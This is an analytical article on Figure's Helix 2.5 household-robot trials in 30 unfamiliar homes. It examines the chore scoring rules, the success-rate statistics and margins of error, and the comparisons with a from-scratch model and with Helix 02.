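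If the task data contained no examples of loading a washing machine, there would be no checkpoint for that chore. Figure would need a single policy that had learned several other chores and could follow an instruction such as "put the clothes from the floor into the washing machine". The instruction would specify the chore, which Figure did in the 30 homes by choosing a checkpoint.

Figure would next have to decide whether to remove the videos of people doing laundry from Index. If it kept them, a success would show that the robot could do something it had only seen people do. That would be a valuable result, similar to what *Project Go-Big* reported for walking but with much harder movements. To claim that the chore was entirely new to the model, Figure would have to remove the videos and pretrain again. Searching the captions for "washing machine" would find most of them but miss any that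 were badly labelled. Figure would also have to decide whether loading a tumble dryer counts as the same chore.

The overlap check would have to cover movements as well as objects. The robot already knows how to pick up a toy, and picking a sock off the floor is similar, but opening the machine's door and pushing a wet towel into the drum may be new. Figure should therefore list the parts of the chore beforehand and report which ones appeared in the other training examples. Otherwise, a robot that gathered the clothes perfectly but never managed to open the door could seem to have learned most of a new chore when it had only repeated an old one.

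Somebody other than Figure should also choose the chore, and only after the company has frozen the model's weights. If Figure tried 20 new chores in private and presented only the one that worked, the result would be misleading even if every home was unfamiliar. An outside group could draw five chores at random from a published list of 50 and report all five results, including any chore the robot never completed.

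## The three chores and the rules for scoring them

The chores in Figure's test are quite different, but each requires the robot to look around, walk and use both hands in a single run. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure picked them for this reason. The time limits below come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, and the last column adds them up.

| Chore | What counts as done | Time limit | Total time allowed |
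|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys are in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 13 to 15 minutes |
| Folding towels | Four folded towels are in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 minutes |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners are in the top third of the bed, and the duvet is flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet | 4 minutes |

### Tidying a living room

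The robot has to find each toy, walk to it, bring its hands to the right height and get the toy into the basket. A toy on the carpet requires a deep crouch. One behind an armchair may be out of sight from the doorway, so the robot has to go and look. Carrying the basket leaves only one hand free for the toys, but if the robot leaves it on the floor, it has to walk back with every toy. In the earlier living-room demonstration with Helix 02, which eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* describes, the robot sometimes tucked a container under one arm to free both hands.

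The tidying clip that 智东西 describes lasts about a minute and a half. If it shows the 13 to 15 toys used in a scored trial, the robot spends six or seven seconds on each, including walking. That seems very fast for a robot that takes more than a minute to fold a towel, so the clip may show fewer toys, or Figure may have edited it. The robot finishes by putting the basket in a corner of the room, which the scoring rules don't require.

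The robot does not have to sort the toys, because they all go into the same basket. The reported rules also do not penalize it for dropping the television remote in with them.

### Folding four towels

A towel can land in a heap with its corners hidden, so the robot first has to find an edge and spread the cloth out. 智东西 reports that in the video the robot opens each towel, folds it in half and keeps smoothing it, with hardly a mistake. It then has to move the towel to the basket without undoing the fold.

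Figure said that the hand movements the first Helix learned for folding laundry included tracing an edge with its thumb, pinching the corners, and putting the extra towels back if it had picked up more than one. The software did not build an explicit model of each towel's shape, because Figure considers such models unreliable for soft items.

In the video, the robot took a little over five minutes to fold four towels, less than half of the 12 minutes the rules allow. A person could fold the same towels in well under a minute. The limit therefore seems meant to end trials in which the robot gets stuck, and a slow robot can easily pass.

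In its appendix, Figure also grades the quality of each fold by the distance between the towel's corners. When a towel is folded neatly in half, each corner lands on another and the distance is close to zero, while a crooked fold leaves a gap. Two people measuring the gap with a ruler should get nearly the same result, whereas they might disagree about whether the towel looks tidy. But the measure misses creases in the middle of the cloth, and a five-centimetre gap that is hardly noticeable on a bath towel spoils a face cloth.

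박정환 does not say how large a gap separates one grade from the next, or what the lowest grade was that counted as folded. Under a strict pass mark, many of the successes could become failures. If Figure published the number of towels at each grade, readers could apply their own standard. It would also help to know whether staff graded the fold before or after the towel went into the basket, since a loose fold can come undone on the way.

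### Making a bed

A robot standing beside a double bed can't easily reach the far corner of the duvet, so it has to work on one side at a time. If it works alone, nothing holds the other side in place, so a hard pull to straighten one edge may shift the whole duvet, and the second pull can drag the first corner out of place. The earlier bedroom demonstration avoided some of this difficulty by using two robots, but they still had to keep adjusting their grip and the tension in the fabric, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap*.

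This chore has the tightest time limit. The robot has one minute for each side of the duvet, and the walk round the bed presumably counts toward the second minute. In a narrow bedroom, the robot might have to edge sideways between the mattress and the wall.

The rule for position is less strict. On a bed two metres long, the top third is about 67 centimetres deep, so a pillow 50 centimetres deep can lie 17 centimetres from the headboard and still be within that third. The two duvet corners could also both be in the top third with one 60 centimetres lower than the other. On a bed 150 centimetres wide, the top edge would then slant by more than 20 degrees. Figure's quality grades for bedding also depend on alignment, so a duvet this crooked should get a lower grade. 极客公园 adds that the duvet had to be the right way round and cover the bed.

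According to 智东西, the robot in the video straightens the pillows, flattens the duvet and then tidies a corner that hangs over the side. In the test, "making a bed" means rearranging bedding that is already there. It doesn't include changing the sheets or putting a duvet into a clean cover, which many people would find more tiresome.

### When a trial fails

Each trial counted as either a success or a failure, with no partial credit. A perfectly folded towel still failed if the robot did not put it in the basket, and one failed towel meant the whole trial failed. A trial also failed if the robot exceeded the time limit or if a person had to step in for safety. After a safety intervention, staff stopped the trial at once.

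These rules leave some decisions open, including whether each toy had its own one-minute limit or all 15 toys shared a 15-minute limit. Suppose the robot needs 20 seconds for each of 14 toys and 80 seconds for the last one, which is behind the sofa. It finishes in six minutes, which is a success under the shared limit but a failure under separate limits because the last toy took more than a minute.

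It is also unclear how a trial ended. If staff called a success as soon as the last toy landed in the basket, the robot never had to detect that the chore was done. A robot that can't detect this in somebody's home may keep searching for toys or pulling at a duvet that is already flat. Requiring the robot to stop by itself and stay still for ten seconds would be an easy way to test this.

Safety interventions depend partly on the person watching. When the robot sways, a cautious supervisor may grab it or press the stop button even though it would have recovered its balance, which lowers its score. A bolder supervisor waits, which makes the robot more likely to fall on something. Figure could reduce this difference by defining in advance when to stop the robot, for example when its hand or foot comes within a certain distance of a person. It could also publish the number of interventions per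 hour of work, since a household could judge the danger better from that than from the success rate.

### Is all-or-nothing scoring fair?

All-or-nothing scoring is simple to check. Nobody has to decide how much credit a half-flattened duvet deserves, and a photograph of the room usually shows whether the toys are in the basket. It also prevents a robot from getting a good score by doing only the easy part. If 12 of the 15 toys lie on open carpet, a robot that can't reach behind furniture could still collect 80% of them. Few people would call a bed half made if the robot had placed both pillows but left the duvet on the floor, even though it had dealt with two of the four items.

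The rule also tests whether the robot can work for several minutes without making an error it can't correct. A household robot needs this ability, and short tests of single grasps don't measure it.

However, the rule treats very different failures as equal. A robot that leaves exactly one toy on the floor in every trial scores 0%, while a robot that tidies perfectly half the time and falls over the other half scores 50%. Most households would rather have the first robot, because picking up one toy takes a few seconds, and a falling robot can break a table or hurt someone.

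Figure's total of 183 failures does not distinguish between near misses, dangerous moments and robots that got stuck halfway. The most useful addition would be a table giving the cause of each failure, such as a timeout, a misplaced item, a poor fold or a safety stop, and how many items the robot had finished by then. Figure must already have had most of this information to score the trials.

The reported criteria cover the toys, towels and bedding, but not the rest of the room. A robot that knocks over a lamp while picking up toys could apparently still succeed, as long as nobody stepped in. A rule against damage would be easy to add, and staff could check it by comparing photographs from before and after the trial.

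### Recovering from mistakes

The videos show the robot correcting some of its own errors, as when it misses a toy and then picks it up from a different angle. Figure says that the robot can also step back after it fails to pick up an object or lift the duvet, reposition itself and try again. 极客公园 describes it changing its stance when it is standing in a bad place, and moving to the other side of the bed. Walking round the bed is weaker evidence of self-correction than stepping back from a failed grasp, because it is a normal part of making the bed.

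A policy can retry without recognising that it has made a mistake. After a missed grasp, the camera images still show a toy on the floor, so the network again produces the movements for reaching towards a toy. Stepping back first is harder to explain this way, because it briefly moves the robot away from its target. The robot may have learned this from recordings in which a person or an operator did the same.

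极客公园 rightly concludes that the robot is not simply replaying a recorded path. But the reports don't say how many errors the robot made or what share of them it corrected. The scenes in the videos could come from a robot that recovers from nine in ten missed grasps or from one that recovers from only three in ten.

The 56% success rate already includes the robot's corrections, although 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) cites them as a reason the rate doesn't mean constant failure, comparing the robot to children who need several attempts to learn to make a bed. The robot could retry any number of times within the time limit, and it still failed in 183 trials. If a household restarted it on the toys it had missed, it might well succeed, but that would be a different test.

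### What people did around the robot

Figure calls the behaviour autonomous, which seems justified within a trial, since any safety intervention counted as a failure. But staff made the mess and handed over the basket, and someone had to choose the checkpoint for the chore, watch for danger and judge the result.

Handing over the basket removes a step that a customer's robot would have to do for itself, unless the owner was there to fetch the basket each time the robot started work. At home the basket might be in a cupboard or full of laundry. The towel and toy rules, as reported, don't require the robot to find a basket. A future test could include this step by leaving the basket in another room and starting the clock before the robot looks for it.

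### Household work outside the test

The three chores leave out most housework. The robot did not wash or put away dishes, prepare food, wipe surfaces, vacuum or climb stairs. 爱范儿's reporter was disappointed that there were only three chores and would have liked to see the robot wipe mirrors, organise food and cook. The reporter thought that 10 to 12 chores with a success rate of 80% to 90% would make limited trials in customers' homes more attractive.

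The number of chores alone is a poor guide to how much the robot can do. Folding T-shirts and gathering shoes would add two chores but few new abilities. Wiping a mirror would add more, because the robot would have to press a cloth against the glass firmly enough to clean it, keep the pressure steady as its arm moved, and notice any remaining streaks.

Fragile objects are probably the most important omission. Towels, pillows and most toys survive a drop, so a missed grasp in this test usually wastes only a few seconds, but a robot that drops a wine glass can't try again. Figure's earlier *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* shows the robot picking up a glass with one hand, turning it and placing it with the other. 极客公园 recounts that after the Helix 02 demonstration Tony Zhao, who heads the rival company Sunday Robotics, asked why Figure showed only plastic tableware, and Adcock replied with a video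 of the robot handling glassware. These videos show that the robot can handle glass, but the thirty-home test doesn't measure how often it would break something.

The chores also did not require the robot to operate an appliance. ТехИнсайдер's *Роботы-гуманоиды Helix осваивают уборку в незнакомых домах* (2026), a Russian news report, compares the test with one proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters a random house, finds the kitchen and the coffee machine, works out how to use the machine and makes coffee. Helix 2.5 has managed only the start of this, according to the report, because it can work in an unfamiliar home but only on a chore that Figure has chosen.

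Children and pets would also change the job. In the test, the furniture stayed in place and the people nearby knew what the robot was about to do. A toddler may walk up behind the robot while it is crouching, and a dog may take a toy back out of the basket. 极客公园 cites both children and pets as reasons why an owner can't leave the robot unattended just because it sometimes completes a chore. None of the reports describes a trial with either in the room.

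Figure also used narrower versions of two chores than in its earlier demonstrations. In those, the Helix 02 robot in the living room wiped surfaces and pressed a button on a television remote, and the two robots in the bedroom, according to Figure, opened doors, hung up clothes and put away headphones. In the 30 homes, the living-room chore covered only the toys and the bedroom chore only the bed. This is a reasonable way to study unfamiliar homes because it keeps the rest of the problem manageable, but the robot has not yet shown the full living-room or bedroom routine in a home it had never seen.

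### Chores that the press added

Some news reports overstate what the test covered. ТехИнсайдер says the robot can find its way around, make the bed and wipe away dust, but the test in the 30 homes included no dusting. The mistake may come from the earlier living-room demonstration, where wiping was prominent enough for eWeek to mention it in the headline. ТехИнсайдер also says that a fixed program limits the robot's actions, which is true of the choice of chore but not of the movements.

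According to Bernard's heading, a robot cleaned 30 homes almost without a hitch, but this doesn't fit the chores and success rate he correctly reports in the text. The robot also removed no dirt, so it didn't clean in the usual sense. 腾讯科技 describes the robot completing the three chores in succession in the official demonstration, which could suggest one long session of housework, but each trial behind the published success rate covered a single chore. Fox lists dishwashers and factory logistics under earlier versions of Helix, and only toys, beds and towels under the new test.

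## Reading the success rates

Figure ran 140 trials of each chore, and the results differed a lot between chores. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* reproduces the counts from Figure's chart. The last column adds a margin for chance, which the next part explains.

| Chore | Successes | Failures | Success rate | 95% interval if trials are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 | 46 | 67% | 59% to 74% |
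| Folding towels | 87 of 140 | 53 | 62% | 54% to 70% |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 | 84 | 40% | 32% to 48% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 183 | 56% | 52% to 61% |

The robot succeeded far more often at making a bed than at tidying toys, although 腾讯科技 describes making a bed as the harder task. Tidying toys accounted for 84 of the 183 failures.

The overall 56% gives each chore equal weight because Figure ran the same number of trials for each. Few households divide their work that way. If half of a family's jobs involved toys and the rest were split evenly between towels and beds, the robot would succeed 52% of the time. In a home without children that needed only towels and beds done, it would succeed 65% of the time. If success at one chore doesn't affect success at the others, the robot would complete all three in one evening about one time in six.

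### The margin of error

If Figure repeated the test with the same robot in similar homes, it would get a somewhat different count, just as 420 coin tosses rarely give exactly 210 heads. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the robot's true success rate.

For a success rate *p* measured in *n* independent trials, the usual formula for the margin on either side is

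1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 237 successes in 420 trials, the margin is 4.7 percentage points. For toys alone it is 8.1 points, because there were only a third as many trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that this formula is unreliable for rates near 0 or 100% and recommends Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals there instead. The table above uses Wilson intervals, which hardly differ from the simple ones at these rates.

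The 27-point gap between beds and toys is much too large to be due to chance, but the five-point gap between beds and towels could easily be, since its margin of error is about 11 points. If the test were repeated, the robot might well do better at towels than at beds.

None of this accounts for bias. If Figure had picked unusually easy homes, more trials would make the estimated success rate more precise, but it would still be too high for typical homes.

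### Why 420 trials count for fewer

The formula treats every trial as separate evidence, but trials in the same home share the same bed, floor and furniture. If the robot fails five times in one bedroom because the bed is low and pushed against the wall, the formula counts five independent failures, although Figure has learned only one thing about that bedroom. *Physical AI* also mentions shared operators and continuous operation as reasons robot trials can resemble each other. For example, a worn finger joint could cause failures throughout a day of trials.

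Figure's resets remove one source of dependence between trials. Staff in the 30 homes made a fresh mess before each trial, so a toy that the robot had pushed under the sofa didn't stay there for the next one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which presents a benchmark for industrial robots, covers robots that work through a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from the state the previous one left. It recommends using the whole run as the statistical unit or otherwise accounting for the dependence. Figure's trials in the same home still shared the same furniture, so the home is the natural unit here.

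Statisticians express the similarity of trials within a group as an intra-cluster correlation. It is 0 if two trials in the same home are no more alike than two trials in different homes, and 1 if every trial in a home has the same outcome. With *m* trials per home and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the overall success rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

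Figure ran an average of 14 trials per home. With a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home, the design effect is 2.3. The margin of error grows by the square root of 2.3, from 4.7 to 7.2 points, and the 420 trials provide about as much information as 183 independent ones.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because estimating it requires results for each home. The table shows how much this value matters. Its second column gives the standard deviation of the homes' true success rates, a measure of how far a typical home is from the average.

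| Correlation within a home | Standard deviation between homes | Margin on the overall rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 4.7 points | 52% to 61% |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 6.1 points | 50% to 63% |
| 0.1 | 16 points | 7.2 points | 49% to 64% |
| 0.2 | 22 points | 9.0 points | 47% to 65% |

A correlation of 0.1 is quite plausible. An equal mix of the spacious homes (65% success rate) and cramped homes (30%) from the earlier example would give a correlation of 0.12.

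For a single chore, clustering widens the margin of error less because there were only four or five trials per home. At a correlation of 0.1, the margin for toys grows from 8.1 to about 9.5 points. But two attempts at the same bed are probably more alike than an attempt at the bed and an attempt at the toys, so the correlation within one chore may be higher. The 140 trials of each chore can't have been split evenly among 30 homes. Some homes may have had five bed trials and others four, or Figure may have skipped a chore in some homes.

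### Results for individual homes

Figure does not appear to have published the success rate in each home, though a 30-row table would be enough to show them all. None of the detailed reports on its write-up gives these rates.

With a table of each home's success rate, readers could calculate the margin of error directly from the 30 homes' rates instead of assuming a correlation. *HolidayFactory 1.0* cautions that such estimates can be unreliable when there are few groups. Thirty homes should be enough for a rough estimate.

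The table would also show how much of the variation between homes was luck. If all 30 homes were equally difficult and each had 14 trials, chance alone would still produce about one home with four or fewer successes and two with 11 or more. One home with so few successes would therefore prove little, but five or six would almost certainly mean that the homes differed in difficulty. Figure could then look for what those homes had in common.

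A customer has only one home, so the variation in success rates between homes matters as well as the average. An average of 56% could come from a robot that succeeds slightly more than half the time in every home, or from one that succeeds 95% of the time in half the homes and 18% of the time in the others. With the second robot, an inspection before the sale might identify the homes where it works well.

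Figure says that successes occurred in all 30 homes, and 极客公园 and 爱范儿 both repeat this. It almost certainly means that the robot completed at least one of the three chores in each home. With a 40% success rate and four or five toy trials per home, about three homes would have had no successful toy trial even if all homes were equally difficult. So the robot may well have made the bed in some homes without ever tidying the toys.

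The statement does count against the possibility that the robot always fails in a large share of homes. If the 30 homes were a random sample, success in all of them would suggest that such homes make up at most about 10% of the total. More trials in the same 30 homes would hardly lower this limit, because it depends on the number of homes tested.

The same reasoning applies to objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of how robots learn to use their hands, points out that the number of objects matters for claims about unseen objects, rather than the number of trials. The reports say how many toys the robot had to collect in each trial, but not how many different toys Figure bought. If staff carried the same 15 toys from home to home, 140 trials would still show only how well the robot handles those 15 toys.

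### From whole chores to single items

A trial succeeds only if the robot finishes every item, so chores with more items are harder to complete. If the robot finishes each item independently with probability *q*, it finishes all *k* items with probability *q* to the power of *k*. Taking the *k*th root of each whole-chore rate therefore gives the per-item rate in the table below. The table assumes 14 toys per trial and counts a bed as four items: two pillows and two sides of the duvet.

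| Chore | Items | Whole-chore rate | Implied rate per item | Rate per item needed for 90% of whole chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 14 | 40% | 94% (1 miss in 16) | 99.3% (1 miss in 133) |
| Folding towels | 4 | 62% | 89% (1 miss in 9) | 97.4% (1 miss in 38) |
| Making a bed | 4 | 67% | 91% (1 miss in 11) | 97.4% (1 miss in 38) |

By this calculation, the robot handles a single toy better than any other item. It did worst at the toy chore because Figure scattered so many toys. With only four, it would have completed 77% of the trials, a higher rate than for either of the other chores.

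Success rates from different companies are hard to compare because companies can define an attempt differently. Sunday Robotics counted each garment as one attempt in its folding test, while Figure's test required four towels in a row. 极客公园 warns against comparing the two results.

Small improvements per item have a large effect on long chores. If the robot's rate per toy rose from 94% to 97%, its rate for the whole chore would rise from 40% to 65%. That would still be far below 90%, the top of the range that 爱范儿's reporter had in mind for trials in customers' homes. To reach 90%, the robot would have to miss toys about one-eighth as often as it does now and make about a quarter as many errors with towels and bedding.

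### Where the independence assumption fails

In practice, errors within a trial are linked. If the robot loses its balance at the third toy and someone steps in, the trial ends and the other eleven toys stay on the floor. A slippery floor makes every toy harder to pick up. If the toys share one time limit, a minute wasted on one leaves less time for the rest.

The published counts are consistent with a success rate per toy anywhere from 40% to 96%. The rate would be 96% (1,876 of 1,960 toys) if the robot left exactly one toy behind in each of the 84 failed trials, and 40% if it collected nothing in those trials. The estimate of 94% is close to the top of this range. The estimates for towels and bed items are also close to the top of their ranges, which are 62% to 91% for towels and 67% to 92% for bed items. If the robot's failures tended to involve several items at once, the true rates per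 item are lower than the table suggests.

Items also differ in difficulty. Placing a pillow is probably much easier than straightening one side of a duvet. If the robot placed each pillow correctly 99% of the time, it would need to straighten each side of the duvet correctly only 83% of the time to reach the observed 67% for the whole bed. The two sides aren't independent either, since pulling one can shift the other.

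Retries also make a rate per item harder to interpret. If the robot misses an object and then picks it up on a second attempt, as in the clip that 智东西 describes, the object counts as collected. The success rate of a single grasp must therefore be lower than the rate per toy, and a longer time limit could raise the rate per toy without any improvement in grasping.

### What the causes of failure would show

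The missing breakdown of the 183 failures by cause would show how hard it is to get from 40% to 90%. The required 99.3% per toy assumes that misses are spread evenly over all the toys. If most misses have the same cause, progress could be much quicker. For example, if the only problem in 28 of the 84 failed toy trials was a toy behind furniture, teaching the robot to reach behind furniture would raise its success rate for toys to 60%.

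Different causes of failure also need different fixes. If the robot mostly ran out of time, faster movements would help, and a patient household could let it keep working. Poor folds would suggest a problem with the hands or the policy's control of them. If the robot often left a toy in plain view, the problem would more likely be how it searches the room.

Even a published count of zero safety interventions would provide limited reassurance. If there were none in 420 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 140, or one dangerous moment every four or five months at one chore a day.

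### How Figure's reporting compares with good practice

Researchers have been trying to make robot tests more rigorous. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes how a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 trials on real robots for each combination of task, policy and test condition, and 200 in simulation. The trials are blind, and the team runs the competing policies in random order from each starting arrangement. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, since comparing 20 pairs of equally good policies would produce about one "significant" difference by chance. The team warns of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

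Figure's 140 trials per chore compare well with this. At a success rate of 56%, 50 trials would leave a margin of error of almost 14 percentage points, compared with about eight for 140 trials. Figure's evaluation was reportedly blind too, but its resets were uncontrolled, which adds some noise to comparisons. The Toyota team avoided this noise by matching the starting arrangements.

Figure also published the number of successes and trials for each chore, so anyone can calculate the simple intervals above. Larger projects sometimes report less. According to the survey, RoboArena ran hundreds of double-blind comparisons at seven institutions but gave neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. AutoEval, another evaluation project, plotted intervals without giving the formula behind them.

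The survey also notes that The Colosseum, a benchmark with hundreds of test sets, used only one training seed for each model it compared. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. Figure's results have a similar limitation because they come from one checkpoint per chore. If Figure trained the bed-making policy again on the same data, the new version might succeed 60% or 75% of the time. The intervals above do not include this variation because they describe only the three checkpoints that Figure tested.

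Comparing two policies with similar success rates takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% requires about 356 independent trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. If Figure repeated the test with a new model and the success rate for toys rose from 40% to 50%, the improvement could still be luck, because the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 12 points. Luck is very unlikely to explain the much larger gap between Helix 2.5's 56% and the from-scratch model's 8%.

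Newer methods can reduce the number of trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that evaluators can stop as soon as the evidence for one policy is strong enough. The method adjusts for the repeated checks, because stopping an ordinary test when the result looks good would make false findings more likely. *Physical AI* reports that a sequential test of this kind needed up to 32% fewer trials. The equal totals of 140 suggest that Figure fixed its number of trials in advance. If so, the ordinary intervals are appropriate.

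*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to graded scores. Its method, N-SCORE, compares how far each policy got in the task instead of only whether it finished. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than methods based on success or failure alone. In Figure's test, an obvious score would be the number of toys in the basket. If the old model left five toys behind in each room and a new one left one, both would fail every trial, but the toy counts would show the improvement after a few rooms.

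## What the comparisons with other models isolate

Because a 56% success rate doesn't show where the robot's ability came from, Figure ran a second model in the same 30 homes. Figure fine-tuned this from-scratch model from random weights, without pretraining it on Index. According to 腾讯科技, Figure kept everything else the same, including the architecture, the optimization method and its settings, the task data and the evaluation. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* gives the counts for both models, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts.

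| Chore | From-scratch model | Helix 2.5 | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 56 points | 5.9 |
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54 points | 7.3 |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 35 points | 8.0 |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | 48 points | 6.8 |

If the trials are independent, the margin of error on the overall gap is about five points either way.

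The ratios overstate the change in the robot's skill, because a trial counts only when every item is finished. If the from-scratch model handled each item independently, its 5% success rate on the toy chore implies that it collected about 81% of the toys, compared with 94% for Helix 2.5. Pretraining would then have cut the missed toys to about a third and multiplied the number of finished rooms by eight. The same calculation gives improvements that are still large, from 54% to 89% for a single towel and from 58% to 91% for a single item on the bed.

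### Why Figure's text gives 9%

Figure wrote that Index pretraining raised the success rate from 9% to 56%, but its chart shows a starting rate of 8%. The chart matches the counts, since 35 successes out of 420 is 8.33%. One more success would have made it 8.57%, which rounds to 9%, so Figure may have written the text from an earlier count and later reclassified a trial. Or it may have copied the from-scratch model's 9% success rate for towels.

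The press has repeated both numbers. 智东西 and 腾讯科技 give 9%, while Fox and a short Chinese news report from IT之家, *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), give 8%. 爱范儿 reports that the success rate rose by 522%, which matches the rounded figures of 9% and 56%, whereas the counts give 577%. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, but ratios are more accurate when calculated from the counts.

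### What the experiment shows about pretraining

The two models differed only in their starting weights, so pretraining on Index almost certainly caused the gap. This comparison gives much stronger evidence than one between two product generations, which usually differ in many ways at once.

However, using the same training settings for both models may not be fair. A network with random weights often needs more training steps or a higher learning rate than a pretrained one, and a smaller network might learn better from limited task data. If Figure chose the settings to suit Helix 2.5, a from-scratch model with its own settings might have done better than 8%. Figure could have tuned each model separately on homes outside the test and then compared the best version of each.

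It is also unclear whether the from-scratch model learned the chores but could not do them in unfamiliar homes, or never learned them properly. Telling these apart requires results from the places where Figure collected the task data.

| | Places where Figure collected task data | 30 unfamiliar homes |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model | Not reported | 8% |
| Helix 2.5 | Not reported | 56% |

Suppose the from-scratch model succeeded 60% of the time in the familiar places and Helix 2.5 succeeded 65% of the time. Index would then have done little to help the robot learn the chores and a lot to help it work in new homes. If the rates were 10% and 60% instead, Index would mainly have helped the robot learn to make a bed at all, and moving to a new home would have made little difference to either model. Figure describes the gap in new homes as Index's contribution to zero-shot ability, but only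 the first pair of rates would justify that description. A customer would benefit from the improvement in either case.

### The missing comparisons

The model trained from random weights is a weak baseline because it had to learn what a towel looks like from the task data alone. In 2026, a company building a household robot without Index would probably start from a vision-language model, as Figure did with the first Helix and Helix 02.

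Training a vision-language model on the same task data would show how much Index adds to knowledge that developers can download for free. If the resulting model succeeded 45% of the time in the 30 homes, most of Index's benefit would have been general visual knowledge, and recordings of people at work would have added only about 11 points. If it succeeded 15% of the time, the robot would have learned something from the recordings that it could not get from pictures and text. Figure could also pretrain a vision-language model on Index, since the two sources may complement each other.

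A second useful comparison would replace Index with more robot data. Figure could spend what it paid for Index on teleoperation in many different homes and pretrain a model on that data. Matching budgets would be fairer than matching hours, because an hour of teleoperation costs more and is more useful for training.

Research by Physical Intelligence suggests that pretraining on a mixture of human and robot data might work best. Without pretraining, the company's model represented recordings of people and robots as two separate groups. When the company pretrained the model on more varied robot data, the groups increasingly overlapped, and the model also generalized better in tests. Physical Intelligence attributes the overlap entirely to the greater amount and variety of robot data from other tasks. Helix 2.5 was pretrained only on people, so it had no robot data at that stage to help it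 connect human hands with the robot's. It still improved greatly, which shows that robot data isn't essential in pretraining, but adding some might make each hour of Index more useful.

Figure could also pretrain a model on Index after removing every recording of the three test chores. At the stated limit of 1.90% per chore, this would remove at most 5.7% of the data. If the success rate stayed near 56%, the robot must have learned mainly from other activities. A large fall would mean it depended on recordings of people doing the same chores.

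### Half the task data of Helix 02

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02. It had trained a Helix 02 policy on data from the same place where it tested that policy. 智东西 reports that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data and no data from its test homes.

This comparison rests on a single Helix 02 policy for one chore at one site. The detailed accounts of Figure's write-up omit the chore, Helix 02's success rate and the number of trials. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched in 30 unfamiliar homes what Helix 02 achieved at its one site. If so, Helix 02 would have succeeded roughly 40%, 62% or 67% of the time, depending on whether the chore was toys, towels or the bed, and failed at least about a third of the time even at a familiar site.

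"Similar" could also cover a wide range of differences. If the chore was towels and Figure tested Helix 02 only 20 times, the margin of error on the difference between the two models would be about 23 percentage points, so Helix 02's true success rate might be 80%. With 140 trials of each model, the margin would still be about 11 points.

Unlike the from-scratch experiment, this comparison changed several things at once. Helix 02 started from a vision-language model and Helix 2.5 from Index. Their data came from different sources, and Figure had about eight months between the two releases to improve its training methods. Helix 02 had the easier test, which makes Helix 2.5's result more impressive, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from Index.

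Halving the data may also have been easier than it sounds. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* cites a study by Fanqi Lin and colleagues, who found, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials, that robots kept improving as the environments and objects in their training data became more varied, while extra demonstrations in the same setting eventually added little. Figure had collected Helix 02's data at the site of the test, so the second half of those demonstrations may have contributed almost nothing. Training Helix 02 again on half of them would show whether this is true.

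### Half the cost and thirty times the reach

According to 腾讯科技, Figure summarised the comparison as a twofold reduction in the cost of specifying a behaviour and a thirtyfold increase in where the robot can work. The first claim equates cost with the amount of task data, but each demonstration can cost more if operators have to take a robot to many homes instead of staying in one. The claim also excludes the cost of Index, for which Figure had already paid contributors $15 million by August. If the task data for one chore used to cost $100,000, halving it would save $50,000, and Figure would need to train the robot on 300 chores to recover the $15 million.

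The reduction in data per home, however, could be much more than twofold. If Helix 02 needed a full set of data for every home, 30 homes would take 30 sets. Helix 2.5 used half a set for all 30, which would be a sixtyfold reduction. The reduction would be smaller if data from one home also helped Helix 02 in others. For example, if each home after the first needed only a tenth of a set, the total would be 3.9 sets and the reduction about eightfold.

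The "thirty" in the slogan is the number of homes Figure rented. If the company had rented 50, it could have claimed a fiftyfold increase with the same robot. The claim also holds only if Helix 02 can't work anywhere except its original site, and Figure has reported no test of it in unfamiliar homes.

The models' success rates describe the difference between them much better than the number of homes in which each one worked. Even the from-scratch model, which had no pretraining, succeeded in some homes. If all 30 homes were equally difficult, its 8% success rate over 14 trials per home would have given it at least one success in about 21 of them. Counted this way, it would have worked in about 21 times as many homes as a robot tied to a single site.

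### How Figure measured the scaling curve

In the from-scratch experiment, Figure compared using no Index data with using the amount it used for Helix 2.5. 极客公园 reports that in a separate experiment, Figure pretrained four models of the same size on 1, 2, 4 and 8 equal shares of Index data, with each larger dataset containing the smaller ones. Figure then fine-tuned all four models on the same task data and measured their action-prediction loss, the error in predicting the robot's next movement, on recordings held out of training.

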